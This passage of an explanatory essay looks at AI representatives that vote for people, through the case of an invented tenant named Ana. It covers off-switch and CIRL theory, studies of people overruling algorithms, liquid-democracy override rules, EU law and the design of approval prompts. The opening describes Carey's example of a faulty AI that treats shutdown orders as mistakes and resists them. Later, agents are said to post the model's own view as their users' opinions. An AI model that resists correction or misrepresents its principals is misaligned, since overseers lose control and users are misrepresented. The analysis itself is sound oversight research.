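Milli and colleagues suggest a way to catch this. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. For each check, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone, choosing the preferences that make the order most likely. A robot that estimates preferences this way should almost always agree with a first order, so if it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations,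 robots using this check did better than robots that acted independently without it when their models were missing considerations, and just as well when nothing was missing. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, thinks the danger is greater than this. In CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals by observing that person. In Carey's example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system values the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty system believes the risky action is better whatever the person wants, and no order can change that belief.

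Telling the system to shut down doesn't help, because it treats the order as a mistake. The sign error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add. If the programmers build in a command that always stops the system, she can order the safe action and stop the system if it disobeys. She then gets a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

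The off-switch theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the system has a correct picture of what the person might want. People mostly need an off switch when something has gone wrong, and that picture may be part of what went wrong. Carey calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button". A built-in shutdown command requires programmers to get one small component right rather than a complete model of human values. It can still fail if the system finds a way to avoid the point where the person can use it.

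*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports Carey's position on the design question. It proves that no single score for a machine to maximise can guarantee, in every situation the paper considers, all five properties in a standard definition of "corrigible" (willing to accept correction). It proposes giving the machine several separate objectives in strict order, so that it considers its task only after satisfying those that protect human control. By this reasoning, Ana's "no" should take effect in the software that counts the votes, whether or not her representative thinks she meant it.

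### How people do when they overrule algorithms

The break-even error rate of 46% allows for many mistakes, but people may sometimes exceed it. Several studies have measured what happens when people reject an algorithm's recommendation, mostly for decisions with measurable outcomes.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to a low-skilled service job. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The study counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Short stays matter to these firms because half of workers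 left within about three months, and the first weeks were paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the managers had spotted talent that the test missed by comparing applicants whom a manager passed over and hired in a later month with those hired first. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired first was only 4%, and uncertain. Where the firms recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive workers either.

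The study is weaker because it didn't randomly assign managers to follow or ignore the test. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would seem to have overruled the test. The results held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) had a stronger design. It examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and the judges overrode it 18% of the time. The judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

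Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them miss court or get arrested again. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants by risk in the same order scores the same as the algorithm. The comparison also required estimating what detained defendants would have done if released, which was possible because the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

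The judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. The other 10% beat the algorithm and seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

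This result is discouraging for people who overrule algorithms, but it doesn't easily apply to Ana. Most of the judges decided from a short report on a stranger, before the hearing began. Ana has known herself all her life, and much of what she knows isn't in her representative's notes. She resembles the best judges when the decision is about her own finances, though she may well resemble the rest when it's about the boiler.

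People also overrule algorithms for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 people to identify blurred images in 50 rounds. After each choice, they saw the answer of an AI they knew to be 85% accurate and could switch to it. Everybody had a short video call at the end, but half knew in advance that a researcher would use the call to compare their reliance on the AI with other people's. That half switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower, even though their pay depended only on correct answers. If Ana's neighbours can see how often she accepts her representative's advice, she may reject some of it to show that she thinks for herself.

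Almog describes a more positive result from a study by Grimon and Mills, in which child protection workers made better decisions with an algorithm's help. Their managers encouraged them to discuss its recommendations in team meetings, and the workers had learned what they were likely to know that the algorithm didn't. How often people follow AI recommendations also varies widely. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time in one trial, while participants in a laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

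Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a compromise between accepting and rejecting an algorithm. In laboratory and online experiments, participants predicted how school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale of 0 to 100. They could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 points on average. In the first experiment, 76% chose the model when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, compared with 32% when they couldn't change its forecasts.

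A later experiment had two rounds, and participants chose their method for the second round after seeing how they had done in the first:

| Method in the second round | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 points | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecast | 24.50 |

The small gap between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Participants chose their own methods, so the people in each row may also have differed in ability. But the researchers randomly offered participants either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made smaller errors overall.

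Participants hardly cared how much control they had. In another of the experiments, 68% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only 2 points, about as many as when they could adjust them by 10. This is useful for a firm that wants accurate forecasts but worrying for a tenant like Ana, who might be satisfied with a representative that lets her reword its opinions but not change its vote. Her satisfaction would be poor evidence that she was in control.

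### Why these studies can't test a person's own preferences

The judges and managers in these studies were making decisions for somebody else. Bail judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, and the firms wanted workers who would stay. Because others had set these goals, researchers could count an override that worked against them as a mistake. If a manager favors applicants who share his hobbies, for example, the firm bears the consequences.

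Ana is in the firm's position rather than the manager's, because her representative works for her and the vote is supposed to serve her goals. If she turns down a cheaper deal because she distrusts the landlord, the extra cost alone doesn't show that she is biased. We would also need to know whether the money matters more to her than the distrust, and the hiring and bail studies can't measure that.

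Angelova and colleagues' method assumes that judges have a single, known objective. They say it would be hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where people may legitimately pursue several objectives at once. Ana's decision is more like those, because she has to weigh her rent against her comfort, her view of the landlord and now Tomas's health, and no law sets how much each should count.

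In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a real charitable donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and also as more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Because there is no agreed right amount to donate, the researchers could not check whether people were ignoring good advice, as they could have in a forecasting task. The participants may simply have known how much they wanted to give.

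The evidence on overrides is therefore most useful for the factual parts of Ana's decision. Suppose the rent rise is £35 a month. She guesses the new heating and windows will save her £20 a month, while her representative estimates £45. If its past estimates have been better than hers, she should probably use its figure. She may still vote no, because the higher rent is due every month, most of the savings won't arrive until winter, and with her hours cut she can't wait that long.

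## What a person may override, and when

Ana has read her representative's figures and still doesn't want the compromise. In the invented tenants' association, the other eight households are evenly divided, and her representative is about to vote yes. She could step in in at least five ways, with different results:

| What Ana does | Her vote on the compromise | For and against | Later votes |
|---|---|---|---|
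| Nothing | Yes | 5–4 | The representative votes |
| Blocks the representative's vote | None | 4–4 | The representative votes |
| Votes no herself | No | 4–5 | The representative votes |
| Edits what it has said about her | Yes, unless the edit changes its decision | 5–4 or 4–5 | It may repeat the mistake unless the edit reaches its notes |
| Narrows its mandate to rises under £20 a month | No or none, depending on what it must do outside the mandate | 4–5 or 4–4 | It votes within the new limit |
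| Dismisses it | None, unless she votes herself | 4–4 | None, until she votes or appoints another |

Blocking the vote, unlike voting no, leaves a tie, and the association's rules determine what happens then. If the app has a single button marked "override", Ana may press it expecting to vote no and abstain instead. Dismissing the representative is the most drastic of the five powers, but it may be the least useful for someone who works evenings, because she loses her vote at every meeting she can't attend.

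### Control over a vote and a veto over the result

All five powers affect what goes into the decision in Ana's name, but none lets her cancel the decision itself. If the other households favoured the compromise by six to two, she could vote no but would still be bound by it.

A person may overrule her representative because the vote is hers. She should not have a veto, because it would let her cancel the votes of all eight neighbours. This may seem unfair to someone whose representative was about to support a deal she never wanted. Giving everyone a veto would make the households equal again, but it would also make it very hard to change anything. If each of the nine households independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all nine would accept it only 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

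Ana may have a veto for some other reason. If her lease says that the landlord can't raise her rent without her signature, she can refuse to sign no matter what the association decides. She would have that right with or without an AI representative, and a yes from her representative in the association shouldn't count as her signature.

Ana's own input is harder to separate from the group's when her representative has drafted a proposal. Habermolt lets users edit any statement their agent has put forward. If eight other representatives have already ranked the statement, editing it also changes what they appear to support. Ana should be free to withdraw her support or propose a new text, but the old rankings shouldn't carry over to wording that nobody else has seen.

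### How liquid democracy treats a direct vote

In liquid democracy, members of an organisation can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who can delegate it again. Designers of these systems have had to decide what happens when someone who has delegated their vote later wants to cast it themselves.

LiquidFeedback, one of the best-known programs for this kind of voting, lets a member name a delegate for everything, for one policy area or for a single issue, as Grossi and Nitsche (2026) explain in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*. When the member acts directly, the software suspends the delegation for that issue and that activity only. Members who have lost confidence in a delegate can recall them altogether in a separate step. If recall were the only option, a member who wanted to cast one vote personally would have to cancel the delegation and set it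 up again afterwards.

Because discussion and voting count as different activities, Ana's delegate could vote for the compromise even if she argued against it. That suits a member who only wants to add a point to the debate. But Ana might reasonably think she had made her position clear. An AI representative can read her comment immediately, so it should treat the comment as new evidence of what she wants and warn her if it still intends to vote yes.

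Votiverse, an open-source platform, has a simpler rule, "a direct vote always wins" (Macrini 2026, *Votiverse*). Groups can change most of the platform's settings, but wherever they allow delegation, members can always vote directly, withdraw a delegation at any time before the vote closes, and limit a delegation to one topic or issue.

However, a member who votes directly can change who casts another member's vote. In Macrini's example, Alex delegates to Beth, who delegates to Carlos. If Beth then votes herself, her vote counts twice because she also carries Alex's. Alex's vote has moved from Carlos to Beth without Alex doing anything, so Macrini wants the platform to show all members where their votes end up.

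Votiverse also has one activity that nobody can delegate, which is answering surveys. The surveys are about what members have noticed, such as whether the park is better kept than last year, so the answers are useful only if they come from each member's own experience. By the same reasoning, Ana would have to report how cold her flat is herself, even though her representative could vote on the heating for her.

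*Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) describes how members can protect themselves against missed votes. In its model, each person names a default delegate, who votes for them only if they don't vote themselves. Two neighbours who trust each other can name each other, so that either can vote for both. If Ana attends 30% of meetings and her neighbour 60%, independently, her vote goes unused 28% of the time instead of 70%. With this arrangement, fewer of her votes would go unused if she dismissed her AI representative.

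The right to vote directly also limits how much power a delegate can accumulate. Grossi and Nitsche consider a case where every member votes directly half of the time, so a vote reaches a delegate *d* steps away with probability 0.5ᵈ. A delegate at the end of a chain of 10,000 delegations can expect to cast about two votes, including their own, rather than 10,001.

This result depends on how often people use the right and how long the chain of delegation is. If members voted directly only 10% of the time, the same delegate could expect to cast about ten votes. If 1,000 people delegated straight to one person and half of them voted themselves, that person would still cast about 500 votes for the rest. AI representatives are closer to the second case, because each person deals directly with a system that may run on the same model as everyone else's.

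### The last moment for an override

A right to vote directly is of little use if it expires before the person has seen the proposal. OpenZeppelin publishes ready-made voting code for online organisations. Under its rules, members take back delegated power by delegating to themselves, but each proposal counts votes according to the power people held when it was created. This prevents anyone from buying votes at the last minute. It also means that a member who reads a proposal, disagrees with her delegate and takes back her power still cannot vote on that proposal herself. Under the same rule, Ana would have to decide whether she distrusted her representative before she saw the proposal.

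*Flexible representative democracy* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2024) suggests a sequence for elected representatives that would suit Ana better. The representatives first cast public votes that they can't change, and voters then have time to respond before the result is final. If voters had to act first, they could go only by what the representatives said they would do. Ana's representative could likewise submit its vote a day before the deadline and message her, so that she could decide whether to overrule it based on its actual vote rather than a forecast. Once the vote has closed, other people may start to rely on the result, so undoing it would no longer affect only her vote.

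The sequence also requires that Ana can see how her representative voted. Groups on Votiverse can choose secret ballots, and delegates who stand as candidates decide whether to show their votes to the people who chose them. Human delegates may be entitled to some privacy, but when an AI representative votes only for Ana, there is no reason to hide its vote from her.

### Replacing a representative's vote issue by issue

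Ben Abramowitz and Nicholas Mattei designed flexible representative democracy as a mixture of an elected parliament and direct voting. Voters elect a fixed set of representatives. On each yes-or-no issue, every voter has one unit of voting weight, which the system divides equally among all the representatives unless the voter steps in. A voter who does step in can give the whole unit to a representative who agrees with them. The total weight behind a yes is then

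yes = (voters who step in for yes) + (voters who don't step in) × (share of representatives voting yes)

The result is the same as in an ordinary parliament if nobody overrides their representative, and the same as a direct vote if everybody does.

Uneven participation can change the outcome. In an invented example, nine households elect three representatives. Five households and two representatives oppose the compromise, while four households and one representative support it. If nobody steps in, the compromise loses by six to three. If only the four supporters step in, it gets their four votes plus a third of the other five, or about 5.7 out of 9, and passes against the wishes of most households and most representatives. Four of the five opponents would have to step in to defeat it.

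Abramowitz and Mattei proved a general condition for the majority to be safe even when the whole minority steps in and none of the majority does:

share of representatives on the majority's side > 1 / (2 × majority's share of voters)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9, so all three representatives would have to side with the majority. A larger majority needs fewer representatives, so if eight of the nine households were opposed, two of the three would be enough.

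Abramowitz and Mattei accept that some people will welcome this, because a minority that cares strongly may deserve to beat a majority that hardly cares. But stepping in also takes time. A retired neighbour can follow every vote, while Ana may be at work even if she cares just as much.

They also simulated 301 voters, 21 representatives and 150 issues, and counted how often the result matched what most voters wanted. Without overrides, elected representatives matched the majority on no more than about 65% of issues in comparable simulations. Overrides by 10% of voters made no observable difference, and below 20% the gain was minimal. Agreement began to rise when 30% to 40% of voters used overrides. It improved by about 10% when 60% did, and by almost 20% when 80% did.

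Choosing a favourite representative once, for all 150 issues, didn't help at all. But the simulation set every voter's view on every issue by a fair coin flip, so knowing how someone voted on one issue didn't help predict their next vote. Real people's views are more consistent, so a well-chosen representative should do better. The result is therefore only limited evidence that, for Ana, freedom to switch to a better representative is a poor substitute for freedom to replace single votes. The simulation also assumed that voters who stepped in always picked a representative who agreed with them.

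This system gives Ana less control than a direct vote would. If none of the three representatives shares her view, she has nobody to give her unit to. With an AI representative of her own, she wouldn't have that problem, and her unspent weight wouldn't be divided among people her neighbours chose. If every household's representative voted exactly as the household wished, nobody would need to step in, and an active minority would gain nothing by doing so. That advantage would return if the representatives shared a bias, because the votes of households that don't check would all be skewed in the same direction.

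### Whether anyone can give up the override

Votiverse doesn't let groups take away their members' right to vote directly. The best argument for such a rule starts from the idea that members of a group should have equal control over what it decides. Revel and Pénigaud use this idea to explain why an AI that has collected everybody's opinions shouldn't replace a vote. They borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit the requirement of "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share". When people vote, they decide for themselves how their preferences count, and everyone can see that each vote counts once, but nobody can verify that a language model has given every contribution the same weight. People also need to be able to contest a decision with someone who is answerable for it, and a model can plausibly justify almost any output without being responsible for it.

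Revel and Pénigaud are concerned with AI that decides for a whole group. Adapted to one person's vote, the argument runs like this:

1. Each member should have an equal share of control over the group's decision.
2. If Ana can't replace her representative's vote, her share passes to whoever controls the representative.
3. She can't know how it will vote on proposals that nobody has written yet, so agreeing to use it doesn't keep her share in her own hands.
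4. She must therefore be able to replace its vote for as long as voting is open, even if she once agreed to give up that right.

The third premise is strong for an open-ended arrangement. Revel and Pénigaud point out that people can't give informed consent to something they don't understand, and Ana would be consenting to unknown votes by a system whose workings she can't inspect. People do hand decisions to lawyers whose work they don't understand, but they can dismiss those lawyers. Her neighbours also have an interest in the rule. If four of the nine households gave up their overrides to representatives built on the same model, the company behind it would need only one more vote to control the building.

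However, some people have a good reason to give up their override in advance. The landlord might visit the tenants one by one on the evening before the vote. Ana knows that she gives in when somebody is standing in her kitchen, so she asks her representative to ignore whatever she says after six o'clock. If the landlord knows about this, he has no reason to visit her. If she weren't allowed to give up her override, he could still gain by pressuring her until the vote closed.

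The same lock could have hurt her badly a few weeks earlier, when her employer cut her hours. A representative told to ignore changes of mind would have held her to what she could afford before the cut. Her message to it would have been the same whether she had given in to the landlord or lost part of her income.

The equal-control argument supports the ban on open-ended waivers, but it gives no good reason to forbid Ana from fixing a particular vote. If she reads the final text and fixes her vote on it, she has used her control early, like someone who mails a ballot a week before an election. She hands that control to her representative if she promises to accept whatever it decides. Votiverse's rules make the same distinction. Groups can choose whether members may change a vote while voting is open, so Ana could bind herself by voting early in a group that forbids changes, but she could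 never bind herself to a delegate.

The override also offers some protection against the landlord. Ana can change her vote in front of him and change it back after he leaves, as long as he can't see her final vote. His pressure would then work only just before the deadline. A platform could prevent most of that by letting her require a second confirmation the next morning for any change made on the last evening. She could still vote as she wished, but she couldn't make a last-evening change on impulse.

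### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

The powers in Article 14 belong to the people whom the organisation using the system assigns to oversee it. For an AI representative, that could be an administrator at the company running the platform. Article 14 therefore wouldn't by itself give Ana the right to replace her representative's vote. An administrator who could reverse that vote without asking her might satisfy the article and leave her with less control than before.

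The article also covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists stand-alone systems of this kind in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The annex also includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. An AI that cast people's votes in a public referendum might fall there, although the wording seems aimed more at persuasion than at proxy voting. A vote in a tenants' association is neither an election nor a referendum in this sense, so Ana's representative is probably outside the high-risk rules.

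Even providers of high-risk systems don't have to comply yet. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement bodies. As of December 2026, whether a person can overrule an AI representative therefore depends mainly on the platform's design and the group's own rules.

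### Whether an unused right still counts

Habermolt gives its users almost every power in the table at the start of this section, but they hardly use them. Low and colleagues report that only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion, and that 82% of opinions had never been revised. In 22 days of activity, the researchers found that 13 users made 48 decisions to edit, rewrite or approve something. An email asking people to review their agents' work had prompted some of these decisions.

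When users did correct an agent, most corrections changed its memory but not the opinions it had already given in other deliberations, so the more active an agent has been, the more its user has to find and fix. Low and colleagues want to replace the single block of notes with separate entries, each linked to the opinions it influenced. If Ana then deleted the entry "would pay more for a warm flat", the platform could show her every opinion and vote that had relied on it.

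A defender of the platform could reply that a right still has value when people don't use it. A client who has never dismissed her lawyer has still chosen to keep him. The equal-control argument requires only that Ana be able to replace the vote, and she might leave it in place because it is the vote she wanted.

That reply works if she knew about the vote, had time to change it and could do so easily. On Habermolt, people often don't know how their agent voted, because the weekly email draws attention to only one of the agent's actions, and someone who doesn't know about a vote hasn't approved it.

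A user's silence is also poor evidence that the representative was right, unless users usually notice errors. To use invented figures, if representatives got one opinion in five wrong and users corrected 10% of the mistakes, then out of 1,000 opinions, 200 would be wrong and users would fix 20. Of the 980 left untouched, 180 would be wrong, or about 18%, which is only slightly better than the original 20%. If users corrected 80% of the mistakes, about 5% of the untouched opinions would be wrong.

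Habermolt's agents appear to make errors that their users could notice. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is", although nearly all of those agents had substantial notes about their users. Some of the 36 users may well have agreed with one another, but it is less likely that so many would have phrased it that way. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view of the topic.

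An unused override can therefore justify less than an actual approval. If Ana saw the vote, had a day to change it and did nothing, she has little ground for complaint, but the association still isn't entitled to tell the landlord that she agreed. The minutes could record her vote as "yes, by representative, not reviewed", so that her neighbours know how much support the deal had.

A platform could also check whether users agree with the opinions they leave uncorrected. It could pick some of these opinions at random, ask the people concerned for their own view before showing them what the representative wrote, and publish how often the two differed. If they rarely differed, the low rate of corrections would be reassuring, but frequent differences would show that people had been in no position to use their right to correct the representative.

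## When the representative should ask first

Ana can replace her representative's vote only if she hears about it in time. A confirmation step deals with this by making the representative ask her before it acts. But a representative that asked about everything would take as much of her time as the meetings do, so it needs a rule for which acts to ask about.

The off-switch game provides most of that rule. In the invented tenants' association, where the compromise has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to Ana and a 30% chance of being worth −20, a yes vote is worth 1 on average if the representative doesn't ask and 7 − 13*e* if she decides with error rate *e*. Her answer therefore adds 6 − 13*e*, and the representative should ask if this is more than *c*, the cost of interrupting her:

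ask if 6 − 13*e* > *c*

If Ana is wrong 20% of the time, her answer adds 3.4, so the question is worth asking unless the interruption subtracts more than that. If frequent requests have tired her and she is wrong 40% of the time, her answer adds only 0.8.

The same reasoning works for other decisions. Let *p* be the probability that the act is good for her, *G* what she gains if it is, and *L* what she loses if it isn't. If the representative would otherwise go ahead, then

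gain from asking = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)*L* − *peG*

The first part is the loss she prevents by blocking bad acts, and the second is the benefit she gives up by mistakenly blocking good ones. For the compromise, with *e* at 20%, the result is 4.8 − 1.4 = 3.4.

The formula counts only results. If deciding about her home matters to Ana for its own sake, as Raz would expect, then her answer is worth more than the formula's estimate, and she may want the representative to ask her some questions regardless of that estimate.

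### Stakes, reversibility and doubt

Suppose the association is choosing a colour for the stairwell, and Ana has a tenth as much to gain or lose as she does from the compromise. Her answer then adds only 0.34. If the effort of reading and answering a message is a loss of 0.5 for her, the representative should choose the colour itself and ask her only about the rent.

Asking first is less valuable when an act can be undone, but only if Ana notices the mistake. Suppose she can reverse a bad vote until the ballot closes, with a loss of 1 instead of 20. If she has a 90% chance of noticing in time, the expected loss from a bad vote falls to 2.9. Asking her first would then make the result worse by 0.7, because she would block too many good votes. If she has only a 10% chance of noticing, the expected loss is 18.1, and asking would improve the result by 2.9. Habermolt's users can undo almost anything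 but rarely do, so the ability to undo an act is a poor reason not to ask first.

Some acts cannot be undone. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, contrasts a mistaken purchase, which may be refundable, with an intimate disclosure, which nobody can take back. Ana might be able to change her vote the next morning, but if her representative tells the neighbours that her employer has cut her hours, she cannot make them forget it. The representative may therefore need her permission to explain a vote that it could cast without asking.

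Asking is most valuable when the representative is torn between acting and doing nothing. With the same gains and losses, and with Ana wrong 20% of the time, the figures are:

| Probability that the compromise is good for Ana | What the representative would do unasked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Leave it alone | −0.4 |
| 50% | Leave it alone | 2.0 |
| 67% | Either | 4.0 |
| 70% | Vote yes | 3.4 |
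| 80% | Vote yes | 1.6 |
| 90% | Vote yes | −0.2 |

In the top two rows, asking helps because Ana may approve a good deal that the representative would have passed up. In the bottom row, when she says no, it is more often a mistake than a correction.

### What frequent requests do to the answers

Each request takes some of Ana's time and may make her answers to other requests less careful. Suppose her representative faces five decisions a week like the compromise and thirty that matter a tenth as much. If it asks only about the five and she is wrong 20% of the time, her answers add 17. If it asks about all 35 and this raises her error rate to 40%, her answers add only 6.4. A representative that considers each question separately can easily miss this loss, because each small question looks worth 0.34.

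Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic data quoted by tianpan.co (2026). Anthropic calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The same blog post predicts that users will learn to ignore agents' requests by the second week, but it bases this on an analogy with cookie banners and browser security warnings, not on measurements.

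Users who approved 93% of requests may still have been reading them. If 5% of the requests were bad, the 7% they refused could have included every bad one. If 15% were bad, they must have approved at least 8 of every 15 bad requests. To tell these cases apart, a platform could check whether people approve more requests, and approve them faster, as requests pile up. It could also occasionally include a harmless test request that an attentive person would refuse.

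Companies that make personal agents expect the same problem. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta executives said asking too often leads people to approve by reflex. Techlicious describes this as a weakness of Muse and of competitors such as Gemini Spark. Ana might get only a few requests a month from the tenants' association, far fewer than a programmer gets in an afternoon. But if her email, bank and shopping agents also ask for approval, the question about her rent could be the fortieth request she sees that day.

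The question's wording also matters, and the representative usually writes it. "Approve the agreement that repairs your windows?" and "Approve a rent rise of £35 a month?" could both accurately describe the compromise, but Ana might well answer them differently. A recommendation can influence her too, as it did the bail judges in Albright's study and some participants in Fell's.

The association could reduce this influence by using one template for every household. The template would show the full text, the monthly cost and the main reasons on each side, with equally prominent buttons for yes and no. The representative's recommendation would appear only after Ana had given a first answer.

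### Ways to arrange approval

A platform can put the confirmation step in several places:

| Design | When Ana decides | What happens if she doesn't answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every act | Before each act | Nothing | She stops reading the requests |
| Approval above a threshold | Before important acts | The important act waits | Some important acts fall below the threshold |
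| Silence as consent | During a fixed delay | The act goes ahead | She may never have seen the message |
| Batch review | Once a day or week | Depends on the platform | Some votes can't wait |
| Mandate | Before the discussion | The representative acts within its limits | Nobody foresaw the proposal |

Asking a new user to approve every act makes sense when there are only a few decisions, because the representative can learn from the answers. It becomes a burden once the representative is writing several messages an evening.

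A threshold saves most of that effort. The threshold could come from the formula, but a simple rule such as "ask me about anything that costs more than £10 a month" is easier for Ana to check. The landlord could get round this rule by splitting a £35 rise into five steps of £7, so the limit has to apply to the total.

Treating silence as consent lets the group proceed without waiting for a reply. Suppose Ana has a 50% chance of seeing the message in time and is wrong 20% of the time when she does. The arrangement is worth 2.7 on average if silence means yes, and 2.2 if silence means the representative declines the compromise. But this advantage depends on the representative's estimate that the compromise has a 70% chance of being good for her, and her silence gives the representative no information to correct that estimate. If the true chance is 50%, treating silence as consent is worth −1.5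 and treating it as refusal is worth 1.

*ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, records that OpenAI's 2025 commercial agent also went ahead in some cases when the user didn't respond. If Ana doesn't respond before a vote about her home, the last view she expressed herself is a safer fallback, as it was when she hadn't yet heard about Tomas's illness.

A batch review replaces many interruptions with one. If the association publishes its final text on Monday and votes the following Monday, Ana can go through everything on Sunday. This doesn't work at a live meeting, where proposals change by the minute.

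Habermolt emails users once a week about the agent's action that is most likely to misrepresent them, so they review it only after the agent has acted. Each email covers one action and links to the page where the user can correct it, which is a sensible way to avoid fatigue.

However, it ranks actions by the chance of an error, regardless of how much the error matters. Suppose the representative has a 60% chance of having misstated Ana's view on bicycle racks, where a mistake means a loss of 1, and a 20% chance of having misstated her view on the rent, where it means a loss of 20. The expected loss is 0.6 for the bicycle racks and 4 for the rent, but the email would lead with the bicycle racks. Low and colleagues suggest more frequent messages, prompts while people are already using the platform, and immediate escalation of actions with an especially high risk of misrepresentation. Escalation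 would help most if it also depended on the stakes.

A late review works better on Habermolt than it would in Ana's building. Habermolt's deliberations stay open, so a user who reads the email on Sunday can still change the result. If the tenants voted on Thursday, Ana's correction would come three days too late.

With a mandate, the representative asks Ana about her limits once, before the discussion begins. She can think about them on a quiet evening, when she is less likely to make a mistake. A single answer can cover many votes, but a mistake in it will also affect many votes.

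Payment companies are now building mandates for shopping agents. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a Google protocol that uses cryptographic signatures to record what a user asked for and approved. A signature proves what the user authorised, but not that the agent understood her preferences or acted in her interest.

Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags. The agent stays within the budget and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but the family wanted a different trip.

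Ana's mandate could fail in the same way. If it allows any rise under £20 a month, her representative could accept a £19 rise along with a clause that ties her to the flat for five years. Wagman wants mandates to include the user's priorities, the trade-offs she accepts, and conditions under which the agent must check with her, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." Ana could likewise require her representative to ask before agreeing to change anything in her lease other than the rent, which would cover changes she hadn't foreseen.

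### How Muse and Dots ask for approval

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can fill in forms, send email, shop and negotiate for its user. Users choose which apps it connects to and what it can do in each, so they can let it read their email but not send any. Muse asks before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and gives users a complete record of what it has done and plans to do.

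A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and controls Muse's access to the internet. When Muse suggests an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. According to Axios, users can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

For purchases, a user's approval can also limit what Muse can do. Where a business doesn't accept Stripe's payment service, Stripe gives Muse a single-use virtual card restricted to the purchase the user approved. A voting platform could copy this by giving Ana's representative a one-time code that works only for the exact text she has approved. If a neighbour's representative added a clause, the code would stop working and Ana's representative would have to ask her again.

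OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, called dots, in the same month as Muse. Users define what a dot may do alone and can add "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that a dot without a task from its user looks for ways to help by using read-only tools in connected apps. One early tester's dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

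In a similar example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought has become $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy by itself and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's Wallet is now available to Plus subscribers in the United States. Purchases through Wallet also need the user's approval. Wagman expects this requirement to disappear, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent."

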